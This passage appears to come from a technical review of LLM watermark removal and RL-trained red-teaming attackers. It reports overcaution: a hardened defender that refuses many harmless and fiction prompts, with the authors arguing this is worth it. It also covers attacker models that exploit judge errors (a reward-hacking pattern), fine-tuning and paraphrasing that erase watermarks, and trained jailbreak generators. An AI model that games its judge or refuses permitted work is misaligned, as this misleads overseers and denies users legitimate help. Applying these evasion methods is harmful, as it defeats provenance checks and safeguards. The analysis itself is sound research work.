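|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token list | Plain paraphrase | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 53.2% |
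| Token list | RLCracker | 98.3% | 88.8% | 26.1% | 1.1% | 86.0% | 2.2% |
| First letters of words | Plain paraphrase | 37.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| First letters of words | RLCracker | 97.8% | 91.9% | 37.3% | 37.0% | 88.0% | 3.9% |
| First letters of sentences | Plain paraphrase | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 38.7% | 38.9% | 38.4% |
| First letters of sentences | RLCracker | 98.6% | 94.1% | 37.8% | 7.3% | 84.3% | 0.3% |

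When a text may lose only minor details (coverage of at least 4), RLCracker does much worse than plain paraphrasing on the token list, slightly worse on the first letters of sentences and about equally well on the first letters of words. At a threshold of 4.5, it almost never succeeds on the token list. Its 37.0% success rate on the first letters of words at 4.5 may be a copying error, because it barely differs from the 37.3% at the looser threshold and is identical to the figure for plain paraphrasing.

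One explanation is that RLCracker learned to satisfy P-SP, the similarity measure in its reward. Huang and colleagues pass P-SP through an S-shaped curve that levels off, so beyond some point extra similarity adds little to the reward. In the re-test, RLCracker's average P-SP was between 0.76 and 0.80, not far above the original threshold of 0.7. Its average coverage, which is not part of the reward, was only about 3.5, compared with 4.9 or more for plain paraphrasing.

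But the damage also showed in the P-SP scores. Plain paraphrases averaged about 0.96, and RLCracker's success rate was below 4% on all three watermarks when P-SP had to reach 0.9. So the problem is at least partly the low threshold and a reward that trades too much similarity for evasion, rather than P-SP itself.

This test may be unfair to RLCracker, which was built for different watermarks. Its headline result, on long texts with the Unigram watermark, had an average P-SP of 0.92, so it doesn't always destroy this much content. The in-context watermarks in this study were also harder to learn from samples, because each text had a different key, and the favoured words in one sample were little help in predicting those in the next. RLCracker's reward weights have to suit the watermark. The study was proposing a way to train models to write these watermarks, and someone who wanted the attack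 to work might have found better weights.

Both explanations are plausible, and running RLCracker on its original watermarks with a coverage requirement would help distinguish between them. The results still offer defenders little reassurance, because plain paraphrasing often removed the watermark while keeping nearly all the content.

### Whether an attacker can walk away from any watermark

The impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues uses the looser standard. Spelled out in full, it needs four premises:

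1. **The detector has few false positives.** For any fixed text, a randomly chosen key leads the detector to flag it with probability at most ε.
2. **The attacker can judge quality.** They can tell whether a changed text is still at least as good an answer as the original.
3. **The attacker can make small changes.** Each random change preserves quality with some minimum probability p, which can be low.
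4. **The changes lead everywhere.** Small steps connect all the good answers without passing through bad ones, and a random walk along these steps forgets where it started within a feasible number of steps, called the mixing time.

Once the attacker's random walk has run for the mixing time, the text is close to a random draw from the good answers, wherever it started. The attacker's changes never involve the key, so the final text is almost independent of it. By the first premise, the detector then flags this text with probability at most about ε, so the attack succeeds with probability close to 1 − ε. If the mixing time is t steps and a fraction p of changes preserve quality, the attacker needs roughly t/p attempts. For example, if t is 1,000 and p is one half, the attacker needs about 2,000 attempts.

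The theorem guarantees a success rate of only about (1 − ε)/2, which is 45% when the false positive rate ε is 10%. The rate is halved because the theorem assumes the fourth premise only for answers of at least median quality, which make up about half of the possible starting texts. Extending the premise to worse answers brings the guaranteed rate back towards 1 − ε.

Zhang and colleagues defend the premises with two main arguments. They say that a model able to write good answers should also be able to recognise them, so the attacker could even use the watermarked model as the judge. They also argue that watermarking requires a prompt with many good answers, so a prompt with only one correct answer, which would leave the attacker nothing to change, couldn't be watermarked anyway.

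They add a thought experiment about why better models help the attacker. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, and the attacker asks for one that also meets an arbitrary condition that only about one in N of them satisfies. A model capable enough to comply has about one acceptable answer left, so it cannot vary its answer to add a watermark.

A defender can't do much about the first premise, because a detector that often flags innocent text is of little use. The fourth is much easier to contest, because a prompt can have many good answers that aren't connected by small steps. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a story prompt for which *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would both be good answers. Changing one into the other a few words at a time would probably produce some incoherent mixtures along the way, which the quality check would reject.

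They also tested how quickly the walk loses traces of its starting text. For each prompt, they took two answers, altered one of them many times and asked a language model which answer the altered text came from. The walks had up to 1,000 single-word changes or between 100 and 250 larger ones. If a walk had fully mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 identified the source in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified it in the rest.

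This is good evidence against the fourth premise within those budgets, but an attacker doesn't need full mixing. Full mixing guarantees removal, but a story can lose its watermark long before it loses its plot and characters. In the same study, rewriting one sentence at a time removed a meaning-based green-list watermark from 75% of texts, even though the models could still identify where the texts had come from.

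The second premise is also contestable, because judges make mistakes that add up over hundreds of steps. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the whole attack with seven kinds of changes on three watermarks, it removed the watermark 26% of the time on average. Human reviewers then compared a sample of these texts with the originals and found that about 60% had become worse, which reduced the estimated success rate to 10%.

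Those averages understate the threat because they include weak methods that an attacker wouldn't choose. After human review, the best method against each of the three watermarks succeeded about 18%, 23% and 49% of the time. These figures are rough because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts per method. The random walk did better in Li and colleagues' tests, with a quality-constrained success rate of 36% on web text, but those tests used other watermarks and an automatic judge instead of human reviewers.

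Zhang and colleagues' experiment is also less decisive than their theorem. The final average z-score for the green list was about 1.6, almost exactly the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. If the scores spread evenly around that average, a detector using that threshold would still flag about half of the texts. The quality loss was small according to GPT-4, and a longer walk would presumably have removed more of the watermark.

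A defender can also argue that equal quality isn't enough for an attack to succeed. If the attacker needs a particular report with its facts intact, a different report of equal quality is no use, and the theorem doesn't cover an attack that must preserve those facts. But this doesn't help a school that wants to catch AI-written essays, where almost any good essay will do. The school mainly has to rely on the attack being slow or the judges being poor, and faster models and better judges would weaken those defences. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' tests, each step of one whole-document method took 213 seconds, so 100 steps would take about six hours.

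If its premises hold, the theorem applies to every watermark, including future ones, but it doesn't estimate the resources an attack needs. A measured attack doesn't depend on these premises, and the resources it used are known, but its success rate applies only to the watermarks, texts and quality threshold tested. For example, Diaa and colleagues' paraphrasers don't need a random walk that mixes or a judge at every step, so they remain a threat even if a defender refutes the fourth premise.

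## Watermarks stored in model weights and how long they survive fine-tuning

The attacks so far rewrite watermarked text. People who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid the watermark by leaving out the sampling code that adds it. Some will do this unintentionally, because their software may not include that code. To recognise an open-weight model's output, a developer therefore has to change the weights so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text.

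### Getting the pattern into the weights

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed watermark distillation in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model that has a sampling-time watermark, but without using the watermarking code. In one version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. If the watermark raises the green tokens' share of the probability from 50% to 88%, the student learns to give them 88% by itself. In the other version, the teacher writes 640,000 watermarked passages and the student trains on those.

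Training a student model to match a watermarked teacher's probabilities works well for simple watermarks. With a green list that depends on one preceding token, the median p-value of a 200-token text was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ when the sampling code applied the watermark and 7 × 10⁻⁹ when the student had learned it. When the list depended on two preceding tokens, the student's watermark was much weaker, with a median p-value of 0.1, which five times as much training lowered to 0.012. This is probably because the student has to learn a separate list for every context, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 single-token contexts but about a billion two-token ones.

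Developers can also edit the weights directly, without training the language model. A scheme called Unremovable adds a fixed random number to each token's score in the model's last layer. Most current models don't normally have the component that stores these numbers, so a user can easily remove the watermark by deleting that component. GaussMark adds random noise to an existing weight matrix, and its detector checks whether that noise made the text more likely.

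*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) edits the model's last layer so that the watermark depends on context. This layer multiplies the model's internal state, h, by a matrix U to get a score for every token. OpenStamp adds a second matrix, ΔW, so the scores become (U + ΔW)h. The developer builds ΔW so that h selects a blend of 254 green lists, and contexts with similar meanings get similar blends. The detector runs the text through the marked and original models and averages log(p_marked/p_original) over the tokens. If the marked model gives a token a probability of 30% and the original gives it 20%, the value for that token is log 1.5, or about 0.4.

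The original weights have to stay secret, because anyone who had them could use the unmarked model instead, or subtract them from the marked weights to recover ΔW. OpenStamp is therefore no use for models whose unmarked weights are already public.

### Durability, and why ordinary text fades the mark

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, use the word durability for how well a watermark survives changes to the model, as opposed to changes to the text. For fine-tuning, it can be written as

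D(s) = the share of the model's texts that the detector flags after s training steps

at a fixed false positive rate. The number means little without the training data, the training method and the kind of text in the test.

Users change models for different reasons. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Ordinary adaptation, such as tuning a model for mathematics, changes behaviour on purpose, but the user has no interest in the watermark. In deliberate erasure, the user chooses the data and the number of steps to remove the watermark. Adaptation and erasure may use the same training algorithm, but a claim that a watermark resists erasure has to hold for the attacker's best choice of settings.

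A short calculation shows why fine-tuning on unmarked text fades a watermark. Suppose the mark adds δ to the score of every green token. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log p over the tokens in the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. The derivative of this average with respect to δ is

(green share of the model's probability) − (green share of the training text)

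With δ = 2, the model might put 88% of its probability on green tokens, while ordinary text has 50%. The derivative is then 0.38. Because it is positive, training reduces the watermark as it would any other prediction error, and continues to lower δ until the two shares are equal, at δ = 0.

Real fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights instead of a single δ, and it mostly corrects the model in contexts similar to the training data. Fine-tuning on mathematical text should therefore weaken the watermark faster in mathematics than in news articles. The calculation also predicts that fine-tuning on text with the same watermark would preserve it, since the model's share of green tokens would already match the text's. *OpenMarkX* confirms this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Fine-tuning on watermarked text preserved detection, while fine-tuning on ordinary text made it collapse. Text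 with an inverted watermark, in which red tokens dominated, also caused a large drop in detection.

### The first tests of durability

Gu and colleagues had already found in 2023 that further training on ordinary web text removed their distilled watermarks. They suggested using the method for chat models that people are unlikely to tune again. Gloaguen and colleagues then compared several schemes on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives detection rates for 200-token continuations of news-style text, at a false positive rate of 5%:

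| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Maths, LoRA, 500 steps | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Maths, all weights, 500 steps | 75% | 69% | 67% |
| Maths, all weights, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| Web text, LoRA, 500 steps | 76% | 86% | 94% |
| Web text, all weights, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
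| Web text, all weights, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Each figure comes from 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little. Quantisation barely affects the watermark, while training all the weights clearly damages it far more than training LoRA adapters does.

Erasing the watermarks also takes little compute. The 500 steps on web text used about 8 million tokens, a twentieth of the roughly 164 million that Gu and colleagues used to distil their watermarks. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which one modern data-centre GPU can do in well under an hour.

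The results for maths make the watermarks look more durable than they are, because they come from a model tuned on mathematics but tested on news. Someone who tunes a model for mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the tuned models on maths answers, none of the watermarks held. Part of this could be due to the subject, since predictable text carries a weaker watermark even before tuning. Whatever the cause, the developer still can't recognise most of what the model writes.

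Longer distillation helps a watermark survive fine-tuning to some extent. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into the much smaller GPT-2 using about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, detection at a 1% false positive rate was 63%, compared with 47% for the shorter distillation. After 2,500 steps on mathematics, it was 81% compared with 48%. But the benefit levelled off well before 9 billion tokens, and a developer would have to pay for this training on a far larger model.

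### One decay curve in detail

*OpenMarkX* describes OpenMark, a watermark first published in 2025 that tries to fix two weaknesses of distillation. A student learns a fixed green list imperfectly, while the detector still tests for the original list. OpenMark trains the detector's rule together with the model, so that the detector tests for the pattern the model has learned. During training, OpenMark also estimates which small change to the weights would do most to erase the mark, and makes the model less sensitive to it.

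The table shows detection rates for the Llama 3 model after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and on sets of maths and code problems:

| Steps | Alpaca, 1% false positives | Alpaca, 10% false positives | Maths, 1% | Code, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 99.5% | 92% | 92% |
| 300 | 54.3% | 72.5% | 43% | 43% |
| 600 | 49.4% | 69.9% | 26% | 31% |
| 900 | 40.5% | 60.2% | 22% | 25% |
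| 1,200 | 26.8% | 44.7% | 18% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 16.9% | 33.3% | 17% | 17% |

With Alpaca, the watermark is still detected in most texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but in only one in six after 1,500. A paper that reported only one of these results would give readers no good way to estimate the other, because detection doesn't fall at a steady rate. It drops by 38 points in the first 300 steps and by only 5 in the next 300. If it kept falling at that slower rate, it would still be around 35% after 1,500 steps, about twice the real figure.

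In the last row, all three datasets end at 17%, but they differ earlier in fine-tuning. After 600 steps, the detector catches about half of the texts from the Alpaca model and only a quarter of those from the maths model, so the result for a user who stops early depends heavily on the data.

Step counts aren't comparable across papers either. In the tests on web text, 2,500 steps is about 41 million tokens for Gloaguen and colleagues and 61 million for Bakshi and colleagues, who used larger batches.

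The detection rate also falls faster than the watermark signal. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for marked and unmarked text, a detection rate of 92% at 1% false positives means that marked texts score on average about 3.7 standard deviations above unmarked ones. At a detection rate of 16.9%, they still score about 1.4 above. The rates at 10% false positives suggest that the remaining signal is somewhat weaker, so perhaps a quarter to a third of it is left after 1,500 steps. This is too little to judge a single 200-token text, but the detector would be expected to flag about 17 of 100 independent texts from the tuned model, compared with about 1 of 100 unmarked texts.

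OpenMark's advantage over competing methods depends on the test. On Alpaca, the paper reports relative improvements over the best competing method of 2.8% after 300 steps and 16.5% after 1,500, which are only about 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points. On maths, OpenMark reaches 43% detection after 300 steps, compared with at most 22% for the other methods.

A developer can make a watermark more durable by accepting lower text quality. When the OpenMark team increased the distillation data from 32 million to 160 million tokens, the detection rate after 1,500 steps of maths training rose from 29% to 72%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Perplexity rose from 4.0 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model. The paper calls this increase moderate, but a model that is noticeably worse than its unmarked rivals may attract few users.

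### Deliberate erasure against OpenStamp

Bakshi and colleagues tried to erase watermarks by fine-tuning marked models on web text for up to 2,500 steps. They compared OpenStamp with GaussMark, Unremovable and a distilled green list on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. All four watermarks weakened, but OpenStamp remained the most detectable on both models.

The attack was fairly mild, though, because it trained LoRA adapters, which did much less damage than full fine-tuning in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests. It did include the last layer, where OpenStamp's mark sits. But a user who wants to remove the mark can train all the weights, and that might change the ranking of the four schemes.

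In a separate test of ordinary adaptation, Bakshi and colleagues tuned the marked Llama 2 models on Alpaca. These are the detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Watermark | News-style text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 69.9% |
| Unremovable | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| Distilled green list | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |

As in the earlier result for maths, the mark faded most in the kind of text that the user tuned the model to write. The two schemes with the best results, OpenStamp and Unremovable, had an advantage because they store their marks at the output, and the adapters in this test changed only the model's inner layers. On Mistral, OpenStamp's detection rate for answers to instructions was 45.4%, compared with 58.9% for Unremovable.

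Bakshi and colleagues also replaced the last layer with random numbers and retrained it from scratch. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still about 352, compared with 15 before the attack, so its text was useless. This crude attack failed, but an attacker has little reason to discard the layer, because fine-tuning the released weights keeps the text fluent while the watermark fades.

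An attacker can also evade detection without changing the weights. After three rounds of paraphrasing by an ordinary language model, the detector caught 17% of OpenMark texts, about the same as after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. The advantage of fine-tuning is that the attacker only has to do it once, while paraphrasing has to be repeated for every text.

### When erasing the mark would cost the model its skill

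Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, propose a different defence. They wanted to watermark models that somebody had already tuned for a task, and found that distillation ruined the task. A Llama 2 model tuned for mathematics lost nearly all its accuracy on school maths problems, and its text was barely detectable anyway. WAPITI instead distils the watermark into the base model, from which the tuned one came, and transfers the change in weights:

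marked tuned model = tuned model + λ × (marked base model − base model)

The factor λ sets the strength. Tuning leaves the model's skill almost unchanged, and the detector reaches an AUROC of 0.92. If scores for watermarked and unwatermarked texts are normally distributed with equal spread, the detector would catch only about 37% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, before any attack.

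Chen and colleagues say that WAPITI also defends against fine-tuning, because it ties the watermark to the model's special skill. An attacker who trains the watermark away would lose the skill too, leaving a model no better than the public base model. This is plausible if the attacker trains on general web text, since models often lose a special skill when trained on something else.

But the weights give little reason to expect such a tie between the watermark and the skill. Chen and colleagues observe that watermarking and fine-tuning change the weights in nearly orthogonal (unrelated) directions. WAPITI relies on this to add the watermark without harming the skill. By the same reasoning, an attacker should be able to remove the watermark without harming the skill. The attacker would have to find the right direction, which is easy if the developer has published any one model in the family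 both with and without the watermark, because WAPITI applies the same change to every model in a family.

An attacker with suitable data doesn't need to find it. They can fine-tune on unmarked examples of the same skill, which moves the model back towards ordinary text while still training it on the task. Such data is public for mathematics, and Gloaguen and colleagues' test on maths answers is close to this attack. They criticise Chen and colleagues for overlooking tests in which the tuning data and the test text come from the same domain.

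Losing the skill also doesn't deter someone who doesn't need it. A person who wants unmarked essays from a maths model can accept the loss of its maths ability, or download the base model instead.

The remaining attackers need that specific skill but have no data to teach it, for example because a company tuned the model on private records. WAPITI might deter them from fine-tuning on web text. They could still have the model answer questions in its speciality, paraphrase the answers to weaken the watermark, and fine-tune on those, although none of these studies tried this.

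## Models trained to write prompts that test safety training

Erasing a watermark from a model's weights requires access to those weights. Most users can only send the model prompts, so they can bypass its safety training only with a prompt that gets past it. Researchers search for such prompts by fine-tuning a second model (the attacker) to write them for the protected model (the target).

### The training loop

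Perez, Huang and colleagues described the basic method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One model wrote test prompts, and a classifier evaluated the target model's answers. In some versions, the researchers then used those evaluations to train the model that wrote the prompts through reinforcement learning.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, describe the reinforcement learning version in four steps:

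1. The attacker writes a prompt.
2. The target answers it.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores the answer, for example with the probability that it is harmful.
4. Training makes high-scoring prompts more likely.

The attacker could drift into strings of nonsense that happen to score well, so training also penalises it for moving away from ordinary language. If s(x) is the average score of the answers to prompt x, training maximises

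average of s(x) − β · D(attacker‖reference)

Here D is the KL divergence and the reference is a copy of the attacker from before this training. The best attacker writes each prompt x with a probability proportional to p₀(x) · e^(s(x)/β), where p₀(x) is the reference's probability of writing x. Yun and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the reference is equally likely to write two prompts that score 0.9 and 0.6, the best attacker writes the first e³, or about 20, times as often as the second.

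### Repeating one successful attack

Models trained to write attack prompts usually settle on a narrow set of them, a failure called mode collapse. Once training finds a prompt that works, it makes that prompt more likely, so the attacker tries fewer alternatives and has less chance of finding another weakness. Yun and colleagues print samples in which an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, asks practically the same question six times. A developer who retrains a model on a thousand prompts like these fixes only the one weakness they share.

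One remedy is a novelty reward, a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones. Researchers usually measure the difference by turning each prompt into a vector and comparing the vectors. An attacker can earn this bonus by varying the wording while asking for the same kind of harm, and Yun and colleagues observed this.

Another remedy is to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, with a method called generative flow networks (GFlowNets). Let R(x) = p₀(x) · e^(s(x)/β), and let p(x) be the attacker's probability of writing x. The loss for each prompt is

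(log p(x) + log Z − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is zero only if p(x) = R(x)/Z, so writing a successful prompt twice as often as it deserves costs as much as writing it half as often. Training can also reuse stored prompts that the attacker has stopped writing. This helps, but not enough. The printed samples from this method all ask how to find out where somebody is.

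*Active Attacks* adds a third remedy: retraining the target so that old attacks no longer score well. If retraining lowers the score of the attacker's most likely prompt from 0.9 to 0.1, a prompt that scores 0.6 goes from being 20 times less likely than that prompt to about 150 times more likely. Every 1,000 steps, the method collects the successful prompts so far, has the target write refusals to them, and fine-tunes the target on the prompts and refusals. It then resets the attacker to its starting weights, because an attacker that has specialised in one weakness tends to keep targeting it.

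Yun and colleagues used an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters, four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, as the judge. A run of 5,000 steps against the smallest target took just under 24 hours, and retraining the target accounted for only 78 minutes of that. To compare methods, they retrained each target on 1,024 prompts from one method and attacked it with prompts from all of them. The table gives the share of prompts that the targets withstood, averaged over the four:

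| Prompts used to retrain the target | Tested with REINFORCE | With novelty reward | With GFlowNet | With Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 83% | 63% | 45% |
| Novelty reward | 87% | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| GFlowNet | 93% | 84% | 98% | 72% |
| Active Attacks | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining a target on one method's prompts protects it well against that method, but this result is not very informative. The last column is more informative because it shows that targets retrained on any of the other methods' prompts still fail on 28% to 55% of the prompts from Active Attacks.

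The paper's headline result is an improvement in attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, "a relative gain greater than 400x". The two figures come from different tests on the smallest target. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time when the target had been retrained on GFlowNet prompts, and GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time when it had been retrained on Active Attacks prompts. Active Attacks is clearly better than its rivals, but the ratio isn't a useful measure of how much better, because dividing by a number so close to zero gives an unstable result. The same calculation gives about 40 for the Gemma target and no ratio for Llama, where the denominator is zero. The 31.28% also varied a lot between the three runs, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points.

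The prompts also work as training data for other models. Yun and colleagues collected them by attacking the 1.5-billion-parameter model, then used them to retrain nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. The retrained models withstood 97% to 99% of the test prompts.

### Exploiting the judge

The attacker learns to write whatever prompts the judge rewards, including those the judge scores wrongly. One of the successful attacks that Yun and colleagues print is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which Llama Guard flagged as specialised advice. A target retrained to refuse such questions would get a better safety score from this judge but be less useful. Yun and colleagues checked that retraining didn't lower scores on six general benchmarks, but those mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so a model could do well on them while refusing harmless questions. The attacker's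 prompts had at most 20 tokens and the answers at most 30, so the judge saw only the opening of most answers.

A simpler judge is easier to exploit. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) first trained attackers on one goal at a time. For malware, the judge was a program that checked only whether the answer contained code, since no program can reliably tell whether code is malicious. The attacker learned to ask for a script without specifying what it should do, and the judge counted the target's harmless code as a success.

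Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, try to prevent this with a reward that multiplies two scores:

reward = bypass × intent

The bypass score is zero if the target refuses. Otherwise it is the average of how specific and how convincing the answer is. The intent score measures whether the answer fulfils the original harmful request. Suppose the attacker waters down the request until the target gives a detailed answer to something harmless, with a bypass score of 0.8 and an intent score of 0.1. Multiplying the scores gives 0.08, whereas averaging them would give 0.45. Multiplication removes the incentive to water requests down, but the attacker can still exploit errors in either score.

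The judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one, which language models do more reliably than giving absolute scores. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judging in AdvGame, their method for training an attacker and a defender together. Rewards during training looked better with absolute scores, but the trained defender gave harmful answers to 14.1% of the jailbreak prompts in HarmBench, a standard safety test, compared with 4.7% when the judge compared answers. When rewards rise but results on an independent test get worse, the model is probably exploiting its judge.

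### Attackers for new goals and new targets

Most attacker models are trained to elicit whatever a safety classifier flags. Padmakumar and colleagues at Nvidia wanted an attacker that accepts any goal described in plain language, so they trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters, on goals such as eliciting insults and threats. They held back other goals, mostly about code, for testing. For each training goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples and five yes/no questions for the judge. The attacker received a reward of −0.2 for output without a readable attack, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a successful one.

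| Attacker | Success on training goals | Success on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Trained against Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 29.4% |
| Trained against Qwen3-8B | Not given as an average | 37.8% |

Training helped on new goals, though much less than on the training goals. The two columns use different measures. A language model scored attempts at the training goals using the yes/no questions, so an attacker that had learned to satisfy those questions would do well there. Programs that check for specific patterns scored attempts at the new goals, and they sometimes missed successes and sometimes counted failures as successes. On a few new goals, every attacker scored zero because the generated instructions no longer matched what the program checked for.

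Repetition was a problem here too, with successful attacks from the trained models slightly less varied than those from the untrained one. A diversity reward improved both variety and success on new goals in one setting, but made training collapse in another. All results come from single runs, so it is unclear which outcome is typical. One pass through the training data took about 15 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs, and the best attacker needed three passes, or roughly 720 GPU hours. That is about 30 times as much as a run of *Active Attacks*, though the attacker was larger and the prompts were longer.

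*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that uncensored models don't automatically make good attackers. But Paulus and colleagues had to use an uncensored Llama model as their attacker because the standard version refused to write attacks, while Qwen models wrote them.

An attacker is more useful if it also works on targets it never trained against. When trained against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the multi-turn attacker in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) succeeded 80% of the time on targets from the same model family and 72% of the time on others. It worked well on a Qwen model but less well on a Llama model, so some of what it had learned was specific to its training target.

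*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attacks transfer between frontier models, but for prompt injection rather than direct requests for harmful help. A 4-billion-parameter attacker model trained against GPT-5.6-Terra had some success against all six other frontier models tested. Without training, it failed completely on five of them and succeeded 0.2% of the time on the sixth, given ten tries. Small models can evidently learn attacks that work on far more capable ones. It is less clear whether this also holds for refusals, because a model that follows an injected instruction may not recognise it as an attack.

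### Training the attacker and defender together

AdvGame trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender, at the same time. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its intent. It is trained to make the defender comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. The defender is trained to do the opposite, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

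Paulus and colleagues train both the attacker and the defender with DPO on the judge's preferences. The judge ranks clear compliance or clear deflection higher, depending on the request. The attacker's reward isn't simply the defender's with the sign reversed, because the attacker would then win whenever the defender wrote gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal.

Training took up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs. The results below are percentages for two defenders, before and after training:

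| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 6.4 |
| Harmful answers, jailbreaks that users shared online | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| Harmless requests answered that resemble jailbreaks | 100.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 69.1 |

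Qwen became much safer with little downside. The Llama result is less impressive, since the model now declines about 30% of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks and still gives harmful answers to 42% of the jailbreaks that users shared online. Paulus and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the weaker Llama attacker, which found too few harmless prompts that trigger them. This seems plausible, and an attacker that wrote too narrow a range of prompts might also explain why some jailbreaks still work.

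Training the attacker mattered less than two other design choices. When the attacker learned only the output format, the Qwen defender's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Switching to absolute scores raised both rates more. Generating the training text with the latest version of each model, instead of a running average of recent versions, raised them to 19.9% and 49.5%.

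CHASE alternates between training an attacker model and a defender model, all on one GPU. The 14-billion-parameter attacker starts without any examples of jailbreaks and trains against the defender, Llama 3.1 8B. The defender then trains on the successful attacks, first by reinforcement learning and then by supervised fine-tuning on its own best refusals, mixed with an equal amount of harmless data.

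Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the CHASE defender against five other attack methods using StrongREJECT, which scores a refusal as 0 and a specific, convincing harmful answer as 1. The average score fell 43%, from 0.479 to 0.272. They also trained a defender in the same way on prompts from PAIR, one of the five methods, in which a language model keeps revising a prompt in response to the target's answers. That defender did better than the CHASE defender against PAIR itself, but it reduced the average score across the other four methods by only about 9%, compared with 51% for the CHASE defender. This is fairly strong evidence that the source of the attacks matters, and that training on one familiar attack doesn't protect much against others.

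The defender became much less helpful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It answered only 44% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, and it did worst when they involved games or fiction. The "0% false-refusal on benign prompts" highlighted in the abstract comes from an easier test, 100 prompts from Alpaca, the dataset that also supplied the harmless training examples. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional framings is worth it because so many jailbreaks use them, though people who use the model to write fiction would probably disagree.

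### Whether a hardened model withstands a new attacker

A defender trained against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's kind of prompts. To test for this, Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, a similar method called TAP, and GCG on the finished defenders. PAIR succeeded on 7% of requests for Qwen and 9% for Llama, down from 45% and 43%. GCG, which produces unreadable strings that AdvGame doesn't train against, still succeeded about a quarter of the time on both. These methods are a better test than a fixed list of prompts because they adapt to the defender, but the researchers used default settings and didn't train a new attacker.

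CHASE comes closer to that test. After the first cycle, Markasserithodi and colleagues retrained the attacker against the hardened defender, then repeated the process once more. The attacker avoided refusals 51% of the time in the first cycle, 62% in the second and 76% in the third, but the answers it obtained became much less useful, with average StrongREJECT scores of 0.47, 0.24 and 0.22. On JailbreakBench, one of the two sets of requests, the score stayed at about 0.31 from the second cycle to the third, so further hardening had little effect there. The attacker continued from its previous weights each time, and a new one might have found better approaches.

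*Active Attacks* resets the attacker after each round of hardening. The variety of successful prompts kept growing for about five rounds, so the new attackers were still finding weaknesses in a target that had just been trained to resist earlier attackers. But nobody trained another attacker against the final target, so its defence rate of nearly 100% applies only to prompts from attackers that had never trained against it.

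On this evidence, a defender trained against one attacker probably can't withstand a new attacker with a similar budget, though the new attacker may extract less from it. A proper test would freeze the defender, train several new attackers from different starting models, and keep training them until their success rates level off. Without such a test, a low success rate may only mean that the attackers were weak.

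### Failures that users can reach

A successful prompt is direct evidence about the model people use. The developer can replay it, read the answer, and then retrain the model or add a filter. Tampering with weights instead measures what someone could get from a model after changing it.

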